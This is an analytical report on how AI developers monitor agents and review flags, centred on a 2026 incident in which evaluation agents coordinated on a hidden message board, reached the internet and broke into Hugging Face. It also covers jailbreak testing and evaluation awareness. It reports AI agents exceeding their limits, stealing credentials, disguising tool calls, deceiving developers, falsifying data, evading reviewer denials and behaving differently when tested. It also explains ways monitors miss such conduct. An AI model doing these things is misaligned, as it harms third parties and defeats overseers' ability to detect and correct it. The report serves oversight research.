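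$$\frac{900}{900 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Reading all the flags would take about 8,400 hours a day at five minutes a case, which is a full shift for roughly 1,050 reviewers. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

The provider could add a second stage, as in the cascades described earlier. If this stage keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, the workload becomes manageable.

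| | Classifier alone | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Reviewers' time per day | 8,400 hours | 151 hours |

Nineteen people could now do the work. But the second stage also discards 90 harmful conversations a day that the classifier had caught, so no reviewer sees them. If only 1 conversation in a million were harmful, precision after both stages would be about 7.5%.

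A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. At five minutes per case, fifteen people working eight hours each could read 1,440 cases a day, 370 fewer than arrive. After a month they would have about 11,100 unread cases, and if they worked through them in order, a new flag would wait nearly eight days. Providers therefore need to rank flags by severity, though the ranking can be wrong. Five minutes is optimistic for an agent's transcript, which may run to millions of tokens.

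### Reviewing agents' work afterwards

Companies use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models. A misaligned agent with that access could sabotage the work meant to detect misalignment. A study from the 2026 winter fellowship of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examines how companies look for such conduct through offline monitoring, which means reviewing an agent's actions after they happen. When a monitor flags something, human reviewers decide whether it is concerning and how to respond.

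Companies test this process by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and checking whether the monitor flags them. The study concludes that outsiders cannot judge the whole process from what companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. In the example above, this would mean publishing the 90% but not the 81%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

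The study recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also calls for synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little. The third would be the hardest to measure fairly, because reviewers who suddenly receive several dramatic cases may guess that they are being tested and read more carefully than usual.

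A monitor can flag harm many hours after it happens, even if it rates sessions soon after they end. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents assigned each session a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion. If an agent does something harmful in the first hour of a 20-hour session, a rating on that schedule could arrive more than 19 hours later. Flags on customers' agents may also come after the act. When a flag arrives, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to halt further actions, keep the records and have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

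Google DeepMind has built a similar system. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an internal prototype had reviewed roughly one million completed coding-agent tasks and sent suspicious findings to people. Most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood the task or were overeager, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*. The company used the results to build a monitor for its Gemini Spark agent that can respond to problems, such as accidental data deletion, as they happen.

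### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left an unusually detailed public record of how people responded to a series of alerts. It happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

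Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI's August technical report gives the sequence of signals and decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
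| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using message boards in June |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 |
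| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had taken place on July 11–13 | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began to stop the runs that afternoon |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI linked the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

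The June 27 alert worked. It came two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation responsible and recognized that its agents were communicating. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Scanning a network may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, people saw a real signal and judged that it did not meet the threshold for stronger action.

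On July 5 OpenAI acted much more firmly, but it treated the problem as a security flaw. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. The leaders directing the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The agents still tended to look for ways around their limits, and by July 8 they were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

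They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. That afternoon they began running their own code there, and in less than 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several systems. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring did not help end the intrusion, and its next alert came six days later.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The stronger wording fits the record better, because staff already had evidence in June that agents were communicating between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

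### Five and a half hours on July 19

OpenAI finally stopped the tests in response to an alert that agents were again attacking its own systems. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They then took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. An agent that can use a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, so a slow response can make the next alert less likely.

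After stopping the first runs, responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, and by the end of July 20 OpenAI had blocked any new ExploitGym runs. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. The response took five and a half hours, four days or ten days, depending on what counts as the end. A company that reports a response time should say whether it means the first action or full containment.

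### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set two targets for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even when both targets are met, up to an hour can pass between the flag and the pause.

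If responders had met that standard on July 19, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. A deadline alone might have changed nothing after the June 27 alert, because the responders had already found out what was happening and decided it was acceptable. They also needed to know that agents in separate runs should never be coordinating. OpenAI is now writing rules that would probably have helped more in that case. The rules will list conduct that requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination and attempts to get around boundaries, and specify who can pause a run and who can approve a restart.

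The targets also shift the burden of proof. Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule makes sense when a pause causes little disruption. Stopping ExploitGym in June would have delayed some test results. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused training on its latest models, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it was also delaying the release of Astra.

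But a strict rule works only if false pages are rare. The experiments that began on July 8 involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 agents and each had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false page, responders would receive about 30 false pages. At up to half an hour each, those would take up to 15 hours to handle. At a 1% chance, responders would receive about 300. People who get that many pages will be tempted to close them just before the deadline, much as Claude Code users learned to approve almost everything.

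An hour can also be too long. On July 11, an agent posted working credentials on the message board, where hundreds of others could use them, only 26 minutes after secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's servers. A person alerted at the moment of the leak who took the full 30 minutes would have acted too late to prevent that. OpenAI plans to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Anthropic says it already has monitors that halt training and evaluation runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. With automatic shutdowns, a false alarm interrupts research, but the company does not have to wait for someone to wake up.

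### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". It also says the safeguards in its products would have flagged much of the conduct.

The dates make the claim plausible. Agents first wrote to the new message board at 16:01 UTC on July 8, about 60 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. A monitor could have missed everything for the first 36 hours and still have given about a day's warning.

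METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, also makes the claim plausible. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages. They wrote about it openly in their chains of thought, where one exclaimed, "We've found other agents!" About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of the first 50 agents, and those chances were independent, it would have flagged at least one of them with a probability of

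$$1-(1-0.05)^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The real chances would not be independent, so the true figure is presumably lower.

But METR did not test OpenAI's claim. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation, and its staff did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that only three researchers did the work, over six days, and that OpenAI limited what they examined. The investigation supports the timeline and the description of the agents' reasoning, but it does not show that a particular monitor would have raised an alert.

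A more serious problem is that OpenAI probably tested its monitor on a case that had helped to shape it. OpenAI says it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of conduct seen in the incident, and the deployed version likely includes those improvements. The AutoMonitor-Bench results showed that a monitor trained on known misconduct can still miss a new kind. A fairer test would run the July 7 version over the same transcripts. OpenAI would also need to run the current version on ordinary evaluations and count the false pages, since a monitor that paged someone about every hacking test would have caught this one too. OpenAI published neither result with its claim.

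Part of the improvement does not depend on hindsight. Before July, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations, so the monitor's recall made no difference. Even the older monitor might have caught the agents if it had been running. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for every internal workload in which models in Astra's class use tools.

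Anthropic's tests show why a model's visible reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor will flag its actions. In the transcript where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to PyPI, Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught two other incidents, though it would probably have missed one of them if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

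Records of actions can mislead a monitor as well. METR found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These findings may be compatible, because METR says the transcripts still contained the steps agents took to set up the deception and everything the agents could read afterwards, though not always the command that actually ran. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

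Even if OpenAI is right about its monitor, paging staff earlier might not have prevented the intrusion. The company's security staff received an alert about the same evaluation on June 27 and let the evaluation continue.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On July 23, Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27.

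That was a quick response, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could not have relied on its victims for a warning, whereas OpenAI might have been able to rely on Hugging Face. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

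The UK AI Security Institute had a shorter delay. In the test mentioned earlier, which gave Claude Mythos 5 and other models internet access, the unsanctioned actions began on July 25 and occurred in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28. The evaluation team started reading the agents' activity within minutes, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert.

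| | Conduct | Detection | Time to stop the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, after earlier warnings | 5.5 hours to begin stopping them |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | Alert on July 28 | Within 1 hour |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Review on July 23–24 | Same day |

The institute was partly lucky. General network monitoring caught the transfers, but the institute had no monitor on the evaluation itself, so a less conspicuous agent might have gone on for longer. The most serious attempt, to insert malicious code into a public software project, failed because a volunteer maintainer rejected the code. The institute is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test. OpenAI, whose model took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, says the institute told it about them on August 3, six days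 after the alert.

Meta also disclosed an incident in August. A misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular had also built the environments in Anthropic's incidents. When two AI companies rely on the same evaluator, its mistakes can affect both, and a warning from one could help the other.

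These cases probably understate how often such incidents happen, because companies chose which ones to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. All the incidents in the table also come from tests with some safeguards turned off. They show how quickly security teams responded to experiments, and companies may respond faster or slower when a customer's agent misbehaves.

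### When AI reads the evidence

People could not have read most of the evidence in these investigations. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and narrowed the set to 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search would have missed.

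METR had far fewer transcripts, about 1,300, but most were extremely long. Its investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 of API credits, about $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

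The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The first reviewer did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately given a misleading account, though METR found no specific case of this.

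METR's investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. To check whether OpenAI had given them nearly all the transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A small sample can show whether records are missing, but someone still has to read the transcripts closely to know whether an AI reviewer has understood them.

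## What tests of safeguards predict about deployed models

AI companies and governments use red teams to find weaknesses before they cause incidents. Red teams are people who attack a system with its developer's permission and report which attacks succeeded. How well their results apply to a deployed model depends on who was attacking, whether the model detected that it was being tested, and which safeguards were on.

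### What testers measure

Red teams that test misuse safeguards record how long an expert needed to get past them, how wide a range of harmful requests the attack worked on, and how useful the answers were. A headline figure such as "seven hours" gives only the time, which means little without the other two measurements.

Testers differ on how many harmful requests a universal jailbreak must work on. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks. In Anthropic's bounty programs, the goal was to get answers to every question on a fixed list. A jailbreak that got answers to seven of eight questions would be universal under FAR.AI's definition but would not have met Anthropic's goal.

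An attack can also make the model's answers worse. In a hypothetical example, an unguarded model answers 80% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. An attack gets the guarded version to answer 90% of them, but only 40% of those answers are correct. The attacker gets correct answers to 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the questions and may not know which ones they are. OpenAI allowed for this when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It rates a cybersecurity jailbreak partly by running the jailbroken model on a benchmark of software exploits to measure how much ability the model has lost.

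### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The safeguards made the experts work harder, but the answers the experts extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

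In one comparison, the institute tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This compares a single search with another single search, so some of the gap could be luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, and the two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the later search takes at least $r$ times as long as the earlier one is

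$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

For $r = 42$, that is about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, though the true increase could be much smaller or larger than fortyfold. The institute did not name the two systems or say whether the same company built them, so the figure does not show how fast any one developer is improving.

Safeguards were much weaker on other systems and for other subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, says that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

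A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences. If that is right, a company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a better model.

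### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak becomes a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength once software can do much of the searching.

Defences also seem to have spread beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, compared with the 10 minutes Davies had cited for harmful content outside biology. The two figures come from different systems and requests, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

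The strength of safeguards still varied widely between developers. In July, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions with a toolkit that automatically combines known types of jailbreak, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

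This is consistent with the institute's finding that experts can break everything they test. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The results suggest that the best safeguards now stop people who reuse known methods, but skilled attackers may still get through.

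Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, four private red-teaming organisations tested it and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, one part of which used about 200,000 GPU-hours, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. If it had relied only on the outside teams, it might have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

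OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more credible. The test also left out the classifiers that protect both models in products, which helps explain why Sol did so badly here but did well in FAR.AI's testing.

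The institute does not get to test every important model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not receive Anthropic's latest model in September 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that it gave government researchers early versions of its models and safeguards and changed its defences in response to their findings. The institute can still test a model after launch, but any weakness it finds then is already in the public product.

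### Why expert hours are not the same as risk

If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find, only one person has to find it and post it for others to use. One system took only 10 minutes to jailbreak because somebody had already published the weakness. Many people can also search at once. If an expert needs seven hours on average and a hobbyist is a tenth as productive, a thousand hobbyists who each try for an hour do the equivalent of 100 expert hours, enough to find about 14 jailbreaks.

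Attackers can also choose which model to target. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so the effort they need depends on which sufficiently capable model is easiest to jailbreak. FAR.AI found that someone could locate the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

Other differences make real attacks harder than tests. Testers who work with a company's permission do not risk losing their accounts. If an attacker needs 500 attempts and each one carries a 2% chance of a ban, they would lose about ten accounts. That would matter little to a gang that buys accounts in bulk but might stop an individual. Testers may also see more than attackers do. The private firms that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's chain of thought and the safeguards'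 confidential rules.

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak also doesn't measure how long the jailbreak keeps working. The institute reports its findings to developers, who try to fix the weaknesses. If two jailbreaks each take seven hours to find, one that works for an afternoon is far less dangerous than one that works for six months.

Even a complete answer may not be enough to cause harm. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The institute also expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar jailbreak. But novices can benefit from accurate answers. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

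These differences make it impossible to convert expert hours into a probability of harm. The hours are more useful for comparing systems under the same test and for estimating how long safeguards delay harmful use. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay harmful uses long enough for defenders to prepare, even if cheaper models with the same abilities arrive later.

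### When a model recognises a test

Misuse tests are meant to show what a model will do for a determined attacker, while misalignment tests are meant to show how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. The second aim creates another problem because the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as a driver may slow down near a speed camera.

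Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented companies, suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave or tools that respond in odd ways. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

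Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested about eight times as often as it appeared in the model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, gives a higher internal rate for Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rates in OpenAI's system card for Astra also depend heavily on the test.

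| Model and test | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Written reasoning | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activity | 6.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, main behavioural tests | Internal activity | About 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
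| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |

The rates have generally risen from one model to the next. Anthropic likewise reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

Apollo and OpenAI found direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. They edited the reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

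How much could awareness distort a result? Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of test runs and recognises the test in a share $a$ of them. Even if it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, its rate of misconduct in the remaining runs can be no higher than

$$\frac{r}{1-a}$$

If the model notices half the tests, its true rate of misbehavior could be twice the measured rate. If it notices 95% of them, the true rate could be 20 times the measured rate. This assumes that the tests it notices are otherwise like the ones it doesn't, which may be false if the most tempting scenarios are also the least believable.

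One of Apollo's tests of Astra shows why unstated awareness of being tested is the larger concern. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognized half of its runs as tests and never falsified labels in those, its rate in the other half would still be only about 0.34%. The awareness Astra stated therefore cannot explain most of the difference between the models, but unstated awareness could if it was common enough. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

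Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internal activity and be able to suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic suppressed such signals in its own experiments and saw some kinds of misconduct increase. Without this access, outside testers can assess only what the model writes.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real people will be hurt. This possibility makes an apparent contradiction in the results for Astra harder to interpret.

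OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed a vulnerable service nearby that they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. UK AISI also used difficult hacking tasks, but its simulations made it look as though the agent had been left with internet access by accident. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than either Sol or GPT-5.5. For example, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and made honest contributions to a project to win trust before submitting malicious code.

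Both tests ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI uses in its products, so the safeguards cannot explain why the results differed. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone but not applied the same restraint to outsiders. Or it may have recognized that the internet in the test was simulated by other language models. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, sometimes pointing to real mistakes in it. The institute does not yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

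If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less alarming. But a model can be wrong about whether a target is fake, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it uploaded harmful code to PyPI. A developer who saw only OpenAI's test would have ranked Astra as clearly safer than Sol, but would have ranked it as more dangerous after seeing only the institute's.

### Replaying real work

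Developers can make a test more realistic by building it from real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models in Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, using the same software and instructions as the real product. Another model simulated the results of their commands, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed copy of the original files. OpenAI's monitor then rated each ending for misconduct.

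Sol received 73 flags for serious misconduct (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), a drop of 53%. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly 30% to 69%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI showed a model the original ending and Astra's simulated one and asked which was real, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, although other models had written those. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious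 flags.

A more worrying explanation for the drop is that the monitor may have become worse at catching Astra. It judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. The number of flags is the number of serious acts multiplied by the monitor's recall, so if its recall for Astra was 47% of its recall for Sol, flags would have fallen by 53% with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra did improve, but this simulation cannot separate the two explanations.

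The test replayed conversations that another model had begun, and each model wrote only the last turn, so the test could also miss problems that build up over a long job. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company says the results are more informative about internal use than about customers' use.

### The version tested and the version deployed

Testers often turn safeguards off to learn how dangerous a model could be without them, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes a test on a realistic company network with the cyber safeguards disabled. Both models broke in, but the institute notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

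The instructions a model receives can matter as much as the filters around it. In the institute's simulations of accidental internet access, Astra carried out the malicious activity in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task did not say whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Later in September, the institute published a higher figure of 29.2%, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The gap between 12% and 29.2% is another reason not to treat either as the rate to expect in real use.

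OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells agents when to ask the user before acting, helped one model much more than another. In simulated office work designed to cause mistakes, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because Astra had already learned much of the same caution in training.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI investigated whether its products would have behaved the same way. It built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task. It then compared results under the simple instructions that researchers use with results under the production system prompt (a model's standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The production setup could reduce the tendency to compromise such infrastructure to less than 1% of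 its baseline level.

That is a large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its August report gives only the ratio. The report says the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case rather than the average. It attributes the effect to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another. The number of agents that would still attack also depends on the baseline. If half of all agents attacked out-of-scope systems under research settings, just under 1% of that rate would be about 1 agent in 200, or roughly 150 out of 30,000.

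OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer over records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Whether that is enough depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose an attack takes ten dangerous steps and the reviewer independently catches each one 90% of the time. If a single flag ends the run, almost no attack will complete all ten steps. If the agent can carry on after each denial, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one dangerous action past the reviewer. In a separate OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer's denials in 5% to 7% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, depending on the version of the test, while Astra did not try to.

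A retrospective check like this cannot show how the agents would have responded if the reviewer had blocked their first attempts in July. They might have given up or looked for a way past the reviewer. The records contain only what the agents did when nobody was reviewing them.

The comparison also applies mainly to OpenAI's own products. A business that builds an agent on the API writes its own system prompt and may use a different harness, so it cannot assume it will get the hundredfold reduction.

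## Checking companies' claims about their controls

Most published figures on how safeguards perform in real use, including OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, come from the company that runs the safeguard. To check such a figure, an outsider can read the company's public documents, ask for private evidence, or get access to the systems.

### Documents, private files and live systems

If a company says it monitors the agents its own staff use, an outsider can use public documents to check exactly what it has promised, whether it has changed the wording, and whether its statements are consistent. For instance, OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differed slightly about its early warnings. But no document can prove that the monitor was running on a given day.

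Reviewers can check a company's claims more closely when they see private evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, internal documents, written answers and interviews. A reviewer with this material can judge whether the public version fairly summarises what the company knows. But the company still chooses most of what the reviewer sees, and it can't share what it hasn't noticed. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

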